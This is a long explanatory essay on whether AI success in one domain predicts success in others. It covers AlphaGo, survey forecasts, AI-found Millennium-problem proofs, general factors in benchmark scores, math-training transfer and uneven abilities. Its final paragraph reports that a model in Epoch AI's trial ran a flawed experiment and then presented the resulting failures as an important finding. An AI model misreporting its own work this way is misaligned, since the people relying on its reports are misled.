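AlphaGo's methods later proved useful for language models. In 2024, DeepMind combined a language model with AlphaZero's training procedure to make AlphaProof, which writes proofs that a computer can check. AlphaProof and a geometry program together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Around the same time, companies began training language models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. AlphaGo was therefore a step towards today's broad systems, although not in the way most people expected in 2016. Researchers built broad systems by other means and then used part of AlphaGo's method to improve them, rather than extending a Go program until it could do everything.

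These histories suggest that forecasters should pay more attention to the method behind a milestone than to the milestone itself. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI has a 60 per cent chance of reaching a milestone in another domain within five years if a new method carries over, and a 10 per cent chance if it does not. If she has heard only that a machine won, and thinks the method is as likely to carry over as not, her estimate should be 35 per cent. If she then learns that the machine won with alpha-beta pruning and a handmade formula, her estimate should drop to about 10 per cent. If she learns instead that the same trained system also writes code and translates, it should rise most of the way to 60.

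### Forecasts for 39 tasks

In the autumn 2023 survey of AI researchers, Grace and colleagues also asked when each of 39 specific tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Each task received about 250 estimates. The combined forecast gave most of the tasks at least an even chance within ten years. It put six of them further away. Four of those six appear at the top of this table, followed by some that respondents expected sooner:

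| Task | Forecast in 2023 | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Solve a long-standing mathematical problem without human input | 27 years | AI agents solved the Navier-Stokes problem in September 2026 |
| Routinely find and prove theorems fit for top journals | 22 years | OpenAI released 706 results at once in October 2026 |
| Carry out a machine learning study and write a paper fit for a leading conference | 19 years | A paper written by AI passed review at a conference workshop in 2025 |
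| Install the wiring in a new house | 17 years | No known public demonstration |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | Within 10 years | A program proved all 12 of the 2025 problems, some after the time limit |
| Find and patch a security flaw in widely used software | Within 10 years | Programs did this in a US government contest in 2025 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | Within 10 years | Robots have folded laundry since 2024, at first much more slowly |
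| Beat the best StarCraft II players using only video of the screen | Within 10 years | AlphaStar beat professionals in 2019, but received data directly from the game |
| Beat the best Go players after playing no more games than they have | Within 10 years | No known success |

Some of the entries need qualification. Workshops accept weaker papers than the conferences they belong to, so the 2025 paper did not fully meet the survey's standard. The 22-year task also required the system to come up with the theorems itself, and the number of results OpenAI released does not show whether it did. Claude came closer in August 2026, when Anthropic asked it to work on the Riemann hypothesis. It could not resolve the hypothesis, but the attempt produced an unexpected advance on a related question. Claude then volunteered to write up the advance as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist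 check it.

The Go task may remain undone mainly because researchers have lost interest in Go. It is still informative because it tests how much practice a system needs, which AlphaGo's victory did not.

Respondents' forecasts were least accurate in mathematics. They also got the order of two milestones wrong, expecting a robot to wire a house a decade before AI solved a problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem. Moravec's landscape, with theorem proving in the foothills and physical work on the peaks, would have been a better guide to that order. The researchers surveyed probably judged a task's difficulty by how few people can do it. Many people can wire a house, but generations of mathematicians had failed to solve the Millennium Prize problems.

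### Two Millennium problems in eleven weeks

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Millennium problem about them was whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, for example by spinning infinitely fast at some point. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), an internal system proved on 8 September that such a breakdown can happen, after the question had been open for roughly 90 years. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 autonomous agents found the proof under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, and that a computer had checked it.

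OpenAI's method was close to the task described in the survey, in which a machine is given a list of famous unsolved problems and solves one without further help. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI set the model on all six remaining Millennium problems on 1 September. The agents worked for about 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages, and the computing cost millions of dollars. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said that they "didn't expect it to solve any".

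The Riemann hypothesis was proved on 20 November, with more human help than the Navier-Stokes proof. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Levent Alpöge's account. He began in an easier setting and steered the search towards another, where he hoped to combine two ideas, and Claude supplied a key suggestion near the end. Because he guided the search, the proof does not meet the survey's condition of no further human input, so the Navier-Stokes proof is the better comparison for the 27-year forecast, which was about 24 years too long.

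Other forecasters also expected much slower progress than occurred. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. As Williams reports, the mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, and superforecasters gave only a 10 per cent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* stated that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved than it had been a week earlier. That may have been true, but the proof arrived three months later.

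Simon and Newell expected too much progress too soon, relying on early successes that depended on narrow methods. The forecasters of 2023 to 2026 expected progress to be smaller and slower than it was. They seem to have relied on how hard the problems were for people, and underestimated how quickly a broad method could improve once developers trained it on work that a computer can check.

### Is mathematics another chess?

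Before either proof, Mitchell asked Strogatz whether machines that outdo people at pure mathematics are on their way to taking over everything, or whether it is more like Deep Blue's win, which did not mean much for other fields. This is the question that matters most for the continuity premise. Both thought science was more open-ended than mathematics, and Mitchell said that solving all of Paul Erdős's famous problems would not mean the average person has to fear for their job.

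Mathematics resembles chess in that a computer can check whether an attempt has succeeded. Mitchell recalled a program by Douglas Lenat, from around the 1970s, that combined mathematical ideas by the hundred. Most of the results were junk, and a person had to pick out the few interesting ones. Proof-checking programs now do part of that person's job by rejecting every faulty proof. A system can therefore make millions of attempts, keep what works and learn from it. No comparable program can check a plan for running a school. Williams likewise suggests that AI may solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

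The comparison with chess also fails because Deep Blue's chips could only play chess, whereas Claude writes code, translates and answers medical questions as well. The Riemann proof therefore supports the continuity premise better than Deep Blue does, although mostly for domains where results can be checked.

The method is harder to learn from this time, because nobody can yet explain how the proof works. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Tao had said in March that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because solving them should take a new kind of mathematics, or a new connection between distant areas. If Claude and Alpöge found one, that would be evidence of an ability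 that might be useful in other sciences, but the evidence would be weaker if they succeeded mainly by checking an enormous number of cases.

People may also have been close to solving the problem themselves. Williams reports that mathematicians are still checking a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If it is correct, people were about to settle the hypothesis anyway, and the milestone is stronger evidence that AI can match the best human mathematicians than that it can surpass them.

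The 2023 survey's question about jobs is harder to score. Respondents most often named computing and mathematical jobs as among the last that machines would fully automate. That looks like a poor guess now that AI writes so much code and proves famous theorems, but those are tasks, and respondents were asked about occupations. Mitchell cites radiology as a warning. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training as radiologists because AI would outperform them within about five years. Ten years later, AI beats doctors on tests of reading scans, yet there is a shortage of radiologists. Strogatz wondered whether mathematicians might similarly keep the work of inventing concepts and building theories after machines take over proving theorems.

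### The AI effect

Many people stop regarding an ability as intelligence once a machine has it, a pattern known as the AI effect. Hofstadter summed it up with a line he credited to the computer scientist Larry Tesler: "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." The historian Pamela McCorduck wrote that each time somebody got a computer to do something new, critics replied that it wasn't really thinking.

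The AI effect makes the domain-by-domain argument hard to settle, because if every milestone stops counting as soon as a machine reaches it, no run of milestones could support the conclusion. Defenders of the argument can make the opposite mistake, known as the first-step fallacy, and count every milestone as a step towards AGI, whatever method produced it.

One way to avoid both mistakes would be to find a task that only a generally intelligent system could do. Researchers call such a task AI-complete, by analogy with NP-complete problems such as SAT. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would yield fast methods for all the others. Similarly, a machine that could do an AI-complete task would have every other human ability, or would make it easy to build machines that did. A single milestone would then be enough to establish AGI.

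Computer scientists have proved this about SAT, but nobody has a comparable proof for any AI-complete task. People call a task AI-complete because they cannot imagine doing it without general intelligence, and such judgments have been unreliable. Hofstadter's guess about chess amounted to a claim that championship chess is AI-complete, which Deep Blue disproved.

Translation turned out to need broad knowledge, though not every human ability. In 1960 Bar-Hillel argued that no machine could translate well without knowing about the world. His example was a short story about a boy who finds his toy box, ending with "The box was in the pen". A translator has to realise that this is a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel thought it absurd that anyone could supply a machine with all the knowledge this kind of translation requires. Language models now handle such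 sentences easily, but they have also learned a great deal about the world, so he was at least partly right about why the task was difficult.

### When is it fair to drop a test?

It can be fair to drop a test of general intelligence after a machine passes it. Hofstadter had a good reason to stop treating chess as such a test, because anyone could see how Deep Blue won and that it could do nothing else. He also had something to lose by changing his mind, since he had to admit that his own prediction was wrong.

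It is not fair, though, to count a machine's failures as evidence and ignore its successes. Let H be the claim that AI is on a path to general intelligence. The rules of probability require that

P(H) = P(pass) · P(H | pass) + P(fail) · P(H | fail).

Suppose a critic gives H a 30 per cent chance, thinks a machine has a 60 per cent chance of failing some test, and would lower H to 20 per cent if it failed. She must be willing to raise H to 45 per cent if the machine passes, because 0.4 × 0.45 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.3. She may lower it again if she later learns that the machine used a trick. But if she is confident in advance that any success would be a trick, the test is weak evidence either way, and she should not count a failure against machines.

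Critics can run control experiments to look for tricks. Mitchell gives the example of Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed whenever he could not see the questioner or the questioner did not know the answer. Hans had been reading people's faces to learn when to stop. Mitchell also describes an AI system that did well on questions about scientific diagrams even when researchers withheld the diagrams, so the test could not have been measuring its ability to read them. It is fair to drop or repair such a test, whether an AI system or a person passed it this way.

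An unsolved mathematical problem is harder to pass by a trick, because there is no published answer for a machine to learn. Even so, a similar question arose about the Navier-Stokes proof. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked with Alpöge on closely related problems for nearly a year, partly using OpenAI's coding tool. According to The Pioneer, he asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on those sessions, which contained drafts of their work, and said he received no answer, though he made no accusation. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release, but that it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. Any such help would not affect the proof's correctness, but it would make the proof weaker evidence that the system could have found the main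 ideas without the pair's work.

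## Does success in one domain predict success in others?

The continuity premise was hard to test when a different machine reached each milestone. Deep Blue couldn't take a translation test, so nobody could measure whether skill at chess predicted skill at translation. Language models can attempt almost any test that someone can write down, and developers have released thousands of these models. Researchers can now check whether the models that do well on one test also do well on others, and whether training a model in one domain improves it elsewhere.

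### How to extract a general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. He proposed that a single quantity, *g*, underlay all the scores. Such a quantity is called a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many different tests.

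To look for one in language models, a researcher starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each test. Tests use different scales, so she converts each score to its distance from the column's average, measured in standard deviations. Call the converted scores *z*₁ to *z*_K, where K is the number of tests. She then looks for the weighted sum

G = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*_K*z*_K

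that varies as much as possible from model to model, when the squares of the weights have to add up to 1. This sum is the first principal component. Its share of the total variation shows how much of the table she could reproduce if she knew only one number about each model.

The share depends on how strongly the tests correlate. If every pair of K tests has the same correlation *r*, and *r* is not negative, the share is (1 + (K − 1)*r*) / K. Twelve unrelated tests give about 8 per cent. Human test scores typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50, and twelve tests in the middle of that range give 52 per cent. A correlation of 0.73 gives 75 per cent. Some researchers instead use factor analysis, which separates the variation that tests share from the variation specific to each, so their percentages are not exactly comparable with these.

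A general factor describes differences between test-takers and doesn't measure how good any of them are. Researchers have found general factors in dogs, orangutans and deer. A single factor could explain all the variation among language models even if every model did worse than a child on every test. Psychologists' "general intelligence" is therefore different from AGI, despite the similar name.

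### How strong the factor is in language models

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests in subjects such as school mathematics, history, law and health. Every pair of tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, and a general factor explained 66 per cent of the variance, compared with 40 to 50 per cent in people. They had reservations about this comparison because the set included no spatial tests, which made it narrower than a full human intelligence test, and because models answer thousands of questions without getting tired, which removes some of the noise that weakens correlations between people's scores. They called their factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflected intelligence or only achievement, meaning acquired knowledge and expertise.

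Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) studied a smaller sample of 77 models in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They found that one component explained nearly 80 per cent of the variation among the models, and that three explained about 97 per cent. Using such components and the scores of models weaker than GPT-3.5, they accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, carrying out tasks in several steps. This gives small but direct support to the continuity premise, because results on simple tests predicted results on a harder and different kind of task.

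The models in those studies are out of date, but newer models show the same pattern. The research group Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into a single index of capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the technical paper behind the index, compares the method to chess ratings, which can apply to puzzles as well as players. The method estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability, so researchers can compare models that never took the same test. In a separate analysis of 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. If abilities such as mathematics and coding were unrelated, the correlation between categories should have been much lower.

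Several studies from 2026 also found a strong first factor. They include Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*; *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026); Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*; and Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*

| Study | Models | Tests | Explained by the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
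| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% of variance |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% of variance |
| Kearns | A large sample from a public leaderboard | 19 | 72% of the variance that tests share |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% of variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% of variance |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 74.5% of the variance that tests share |

Zhu came closest to measuring the continuity premise. Four of his twelve benchmarks imitate paid professional work or multi-step tool use. He hid each of these four in turn and predicted the models' scores on it from the other eleven. A simple average of the other scores accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in the hidden ones, and three separate factors raised this to 81 per cent. A buyer who knows how a model does on academic tests and a few kinds of office work can therefore make a good guess about another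 kind. Hiding all four work benchmarks at once would have been a harder test.

### Why the scores might move together

Test scores can correlate without depending on a common ability. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Newer language models likewise tend to be larger and trained on more data, so a 2026 model will beat a 2023 model at nearly everything, whether or not the skills are related.

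One can check by calculating how strongly two tests, A and B, correlate among models of the same age. If *r*_AB is their ordinary correlation, and *r*_AT and *r*_BT are their correlations with release date, the adjusted correlation is

(*r*_AB − *r*_AT · *r*_BT) / √((1 − *r*_AT²)(1 − *r*_BT²)).

If two tests correlate at 0.73 and each correlates with release date at 0.7, their correlation after adjusting for release date is (0.73 − 0.49) / 0.51, or 0.47. Release date accounts for much of the original correlation, but a good deal remains.

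Real data show a similar pattern. Kearns controlled for the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a model, and the average correlation between his tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. When he included size in the statistical model and allowed for scores levelling off near the top and bottom of the scale, he found two factors of similar importance instead of one dominant factor. Krakauer removed the trend over time, and his first component still explained 77 per cent of the variance, down from 90. Zhu made a similar adjustment and his figure fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, but with only 96 complete rows of data he could not rule out that the true drop was zero.

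The factor may also be weakening. In Krakauer's data, it explained 92 per cent of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 per cent among those released from September 2024 onwards, when models that reason at length before answering began to appear. The first figure comes from eight models and the second from four, so the evidence for a decline is weak and more data are needed.

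A general factor that remains after such adjustments need not be a single ability either. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that one can arise because tests draw on overlapping sets of skills. If there were 100 unrelated small skills, and each test drew equally on 70 of them picked at random, any two tests would share about 49 skills and their scores would correlate at about 49/70, or 0.7. A factor analysis would find a strong general factor even though the skills are unrelated.

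A forecaster can use this pattern without knowing its cause. If models improve at everything because developers keep making them bigger, success in one domain is evidence of coming success in others for as long as developers keep doing so. In Thomson's picture, the same holds for any new domain that draws on the same 100 skills. But the cause determines where the pattern stops. A domain that depends on skills outside the hundred, or on data that nobody has collected, will benefit little.

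The table of scores cannot show where that boundary lies. If every model scores zero on a test, the scores don't vary, so the test contributes nothing to the analysis. The analysis can therefore find a strong general factor no matter how many tasks all the models fail. The table also leaves out machines like Deep Blue, which would have scored zero on almost everything. Because it covers systems that developers meant to be broad, it isn't evidence that a machine good at one thing tends to be good at others.

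### One deep ability or many purchased ones

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well models do at tasks that look unrelated, so developers who improve that ability improve performance on all those tasks. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work, but developers pay to improve all of them because customers want them all.

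The evidence for choosing between the two worlds comes from the variance that the first component leaves unexplained, which was about half the total in this data set. A second component was borderline statistically significant. It gave positive weight to several tests of working as an agent and negative weight to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Anthropic's, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Epoch AI treats this as weak evidence for the contingent world. The evidence is also dated, since the most recent models involved were Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5. Williams reports that Claude has since helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. That success fits either world, because Anthropic may have improved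 a general ability or invested in mathematics separately.

In a larger study, *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) also found limits to the general factor. They compared six possible structures using more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard, and chose one with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. Larger models usually did better, but increasing size could raise scores on one benchmark while scores on another fell.

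In the contingent world, AI could still match people in one domain after another, but each domain would need its own data and training, so the successes would continue only while somebody paid for them. The continuity premise would then depend on the persistence premise, and AI could take a long time to match people in an unprofitable domain. In the deep world, progress in profitable domains would carry over to unprofitable ones. AI would tend to match people in the various domains at around the same time, so the wait for the last one would be shorter.

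### Does training in mathematics help elsewhere?

An experiment can separate these possibilities better than a table of correlations can. Researchers train one model in a single domain and measure how its performance changes in the others. Any improvement in those other domains is caused by the training and is called transfer.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 publicly available models that developers had tuned to reason. For most of the models that had become good at mathematics, the gains did not transfer to other domains. But the models differed in size, design and training data, so Huan and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of a single 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematical problems by different methods.

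In supervised training, a copy learned to imitate worked solutions that a larger model had written. In reinforcement learning, a copy wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was correct. These were some of the scores, in per cent:

| Test | Before training | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
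| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Questions in a conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

Both methods greatly improved the model's mathematics. Reinforcement learning also improved every other score in the table, though only slightly for medicine and following instructions. Supervised training also improved science and planning but lowered the remaining scores. No one could have predicted from the gain in mathematics alone whether the model would get better or worse at programming.

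Huan and colleagues examined the models' internals to find the reason. Supervised training had changed the models' internal representations more than reinforcement learning had, and had shifted the probabilities of many words, including words irrelevant to the problem. Reinforcement learning had mainly changed the probabilities of words that connect steps in an argument, such as "but" and "so". This makes sense, because a model trained to imitate another has to adopt its whole writing style, while a model rewarded for correct answers can keep its own style and only has to make successful attempts more likely.

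The study's measure of transfer was the average relative gain in other domains divided by the gain in mathematics. For reinforcement learning, the result was about 80 per cent for other reasoning tasks and 29 per cent for tasks that need little reasoning. The 80 per cent figure is less impressive than it looks because most of it comes from the planning test, where the model started so low that its score rose sixfold. The score rose just as much after supervised training, and some of the gain may reflect learning to answer in the expected form. The improvement in programming, from 29.7 to 40.6 per cent, is better evidence of transfer.

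These results show that transfer between domains can happen, which correlations alone could not establish. They come from one fairly small model, tested only on text. They are also some evidence against a purely deep world, in which the copies that improved so much at mathematics should have improved at everything.

### Office work and software

Benchmarks are mostly collections of questions with known answers, but few jobs consist of answering such questions. In a study of text-based work, Mertens and colleagues at MIT instead had experienced workers grade the models' answers. The workers rated each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see it. A rating of 7 or more counted as a success, meaning that the manager could use the work without editing it. Across all 41 models, 60 per cent of answers met this standard. About half were at least as good as an average worker's, and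 27 per cent were better.

Models' success rates differed only modestly between occupations. If success in one kind of work were a poor predictor of success in another, models would be expected to do very well in some occupations and fail in others. The first version of the study, with over 17,000 evaluations, found success rates from 47 per cent in legal work to 73 per cent in installation, maintenance and repair. In the larger July 2026 version, the range narrowed to 49.8–69.0 per cent, with the same two fields at the ends. Newer models also improved by broadly similar amounts in most fields.

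Repair work ranks highest because the study left out purely physical tasks. The researchers used GPT-4 to select tasks on which a language model could save a worker at least a tenth of the time. A model may write good instructions for replacing a boiler without being able to replace one. Each task also had to fit in a single written request with all the necessary information, which excluded much of what makes office work difficult, such as finding out what a client really wants. The study therefore supports the continuity premise across many kinds of text-based work but does not test it on other work.

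METR measures progress mostly on software tasks. Its time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

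The two sets of results differ in how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Mertens and colleagues modelled the relationship as

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α + β log₁₀ *T*,

where *p* is the probability of success, *T* is the time a person needs, and α and β are constants. They estimated β at −0.27 for text-based work, compared with −1.08 for METR's earlier data. If a model succeeds at 60 per cent of one-hour tasks, it should succeed at about 53 per cent of ten-hour tasks on the first estimate, but only about 34 per cent on the second. In software, a better model therefore brings a band of longer tasks within reach fairly suddenly, which Mertens and colleagues call a crashing wave. In other text-based work, tasks of every length improve together, like a rising tide.

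This difference makes time horizons misleading as a common measure, because on a nearly flat curve a small improvement moves the horizon a long way. At the MIT slope, the horizon doubles when success on a given task rises from 60 to 62 per cent, while at the steeper slope success must rise from 60 to 67 per cent. Mertens and colleagues found that the horizon in their data doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's figure, but they prefer to report the change in success rates, which was 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

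They tested several explanations for the different slopes. Leaving the shortest tasks out of METR's data hardly changed its slope, and errors in workers' time estimates would have to be implausibly large to explain the gap. The most likely reason is that the work is different. METR's earlier software tasks usually required a long chain of steps to end in one correct result, whereas a report or a lesson plan can be good enough in many ways. Progress in software is therefore evidence that other domains will progress, but it does not reliably predict how fast.

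### What a passed test reveals

Roitblat objects that success on a test does not reveal the method behind it, and his objection applies to all of this evidence. He illustrates it with an old puzzle about a draughtboard with two diagonally opposite corner squares cut off, which leaves 62 squares. The task is to determine whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can cover them.

A computer could try every arrangement of dominoes and find that none works, but it would have to start again for a larger board. Someone with more insight would notice that each domino covers one black square and one red one, and that the two missing corners are the same colour, leaving 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. This proves that dominoes can't cover the board without the need to try any arrangements, and the same argument works for any larger board with an even number of squares on each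 side. Both solvers get the original puzzle right, but only the second has learned something that helps with the next one.

Psychologists can partly ignore this problem when they test people. A child's vocabulary is some guide to her other abilities because she picked it up in ordinary life. A language model's designers determine its vocabulary and much of what it practises, and its training data may include the test or thousands like it. Roitblat goes too far in concluding that tests made for people have no validity for machines, because Zhu's hidden scores could be predicted from the others, and a score that predicts other scores has some validity. But he is right that predicting one benchmark score from others does not show whether a model used general methods or had practised for each test separately.

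He also points out that people do part of the work before a test begins, by turning a vague difficulty into a problem with a definite goal and a way to recognise success. If nearly all benchmarks use problems prepared this way, correlations between benchmark scores are weak evidence of how a machine would perform on problems that nobody has prepared.

### Eight successes out of ten

A calculation shows how much a record of successes should move a forecaster who takes this objection seriously. Suppose she considers two explanations equally likely. Either a general process is at work, which matches people in any given domain with probability 0.9, or developers engineer each domain separately and succeed with probability 0.5. She then learns that AI has matched people in eight domains out of ten. If the domains are independent under each explanation, the evidence favours the general process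 by a factor of

(0.9⁸ × 0.1²) / (0.5⁸ × 0.5²) ≈ 4.4.

Even odds become 4.4 to 1, so she should now give the general process a probability of about 82 per cent. Her forecast for success in an eleventh domain also rises, from 70 per cent (halfway between 90 and 50) to about 83 per cent, which is the kind of increase the continuity premise describes.

The result depends heavily on the number of failures. With seven successes, her probability for the general process would fall to 33 per cent, and with nine it would rise to 98 per cent. So a critic and a defender who disagree about, say, whether AI has matched translators could reach opposite conclusions from almost the same record.

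Suppose somebody chose the ten domains because they were easy to score. A domain with a quick, automatic score, such as formal proof, is also easy to engineer for, so separate engineering might also succeed with probability 0.9. The record is then equally likely under both explanations, so the factor is 1 and the odds stay even. Her forecast for a domain that is hard to score remains at 70 per cent, however many easily scored domains AI has mastered.

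Real records lie somewhere in between, and it matters which domains the failures are in as well as how many there are. Suppose the system succeeded in eight of ten domains, but five of the ten were easy to score and both failures were among the other five. Only those other five would be informative. Three successes out of five favour separate engineering, so her probability for the general process would fall to about 19 per cent. If she had treated all ten domains as informative, the eight successes would have led her to the opposite conclusion.

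Successes in overlapping domains also provide less evidence. In Ilić and Gignac's data, scores on three sets of knowledge questions, on subjects from law to marketing, correlated at 0.98 or more. A model that does well on one set will almost certainly do well on the others, so all three provide little more evidence than one. If all ten of the forecaster's domains were nearly identical, ten successes would raise her probability only to about 64 per cent, the same as one success.

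Most of the evidence about language models comes from domains that are easy to score, because researchers can build benchmarks for them. The MIT study is a partial exception, since people had to judge the work, and its fairly even results across occupations are harder to explain by selection. However, the researchers still chose tasks that suited a language model. Installing wiring, caring for a toddler and running a school for a year are slow and expensive to score, so developers cannot have a model practise them a million times. One success at any of these would raise the forecaster's estimate from 50 to 64 per cent, a bigger increase than a hundred more wins on automatically marked tests would produce.

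## How uneven are the abilities of current systems?

The strong correlations between test scores are compatible with very uneven abilities, because a model that ranks first on every test can still be far better at some than at others. The lowest scores matter most to the domain-by-domain argument, because a single domain where machines never match people would make its conclusion false.

### One model's scores

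OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on dozens of benchmarks for its release in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, which consists of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. It scored 72.6 per cent, counting partial credit, on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates ordinary computer programs in tasks that take it about 40 minutes each. It scored 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which tests how well a model automates professional work.

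The differences between these figures don't measure unevenness, because test writers choose how hard their tests are. For example, GDPval and GDPx both cover valuable professional work. The data company Mercor lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 85.6 per cent on the original GDPval, which covers 44 occupations. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) limited *GDPx* to fields where they expect advanced AI to be most valuable, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and the best model scored 12 per cent. To find out where a machine is weak compared with people, researchers have to give people the same questions.

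A model can also look broader than it is when it is credited with the achievements of its company's other models. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that OpenAI credited the Navier-Stokes proof to an internal model more capable than Astra, so the proof does not belong in Astra's profile.

### Easy questions, sixteen times over

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google looked for questions that most people find easy but that at least one leading model had got wrong. They ended up with 544 questions in 136 groups of four. Each group has an original question and three variants that change details, such as names or layout, but require the same skill. One task is to count the coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture that have no steam rising from them.

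Each of 18 models answered every question six times. From these attempts, Kelly and colleagues calculated the chance that a model would get all sixteen answers right if it answered each of the four questions in a group four times. The top five models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try but averaged 86 per cent on the stricter measure.

Some drop was inevitable. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the models, answered correctly 97.8 per cent of the time. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have given sixteen correct answers in a row about 70 per cent of the time (0.978¹⁶). It did so 92.4 per cent of the time, so most of its errors must come from a few questions that it nearly always gets wrong.

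These results do not establish that people are more reliable than the models. Four people tried the original question in each group, and Kelly and colleagues kept only the groups where at least three answered it correctly. Even after this selection, people answered 90.8 per cent of the questions correctly, a lower score than any of the top five models. Nobody tested whether people could give sixteen correct answers in a row.

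People were most accurate on visual questions and least accurate on mathematics and the manipulation of symbols, while models showed the opposite pattern. Across 19 kinds of question, human and model accuracy were negatively correlated (−0.64). People did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Models did poorly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which were among the easiest tasks for people. Visual errors made up 73 per cent of the models' wrong answers. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses in models, using 2,876 visual questions chosen because people find them easy.

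Moravec's landscape predicts this pattern, because it places old survival skills such as sight on its peaks. But the best model no longer falls far short on visual tasks. On the strict measure, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.2 per cent on visual questions, compared with 98.3 per cent on mathematical and symbolic ones.

### Work that a client would accept

Few jobs resemble exam questions, so Epoch AI tried to automate its own staff's work. In the first round, in October, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders applied the same standards as for employees, so a score of 100 per cent would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. The highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

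A model that scores 65 per cent may have met only the easier requirements, so the score doesn't show that it is 65 per cent of the way to doing the job. In one task, Astra ran an experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. An employee who submitted that would have to redo the work, even if it met the other requirements well.

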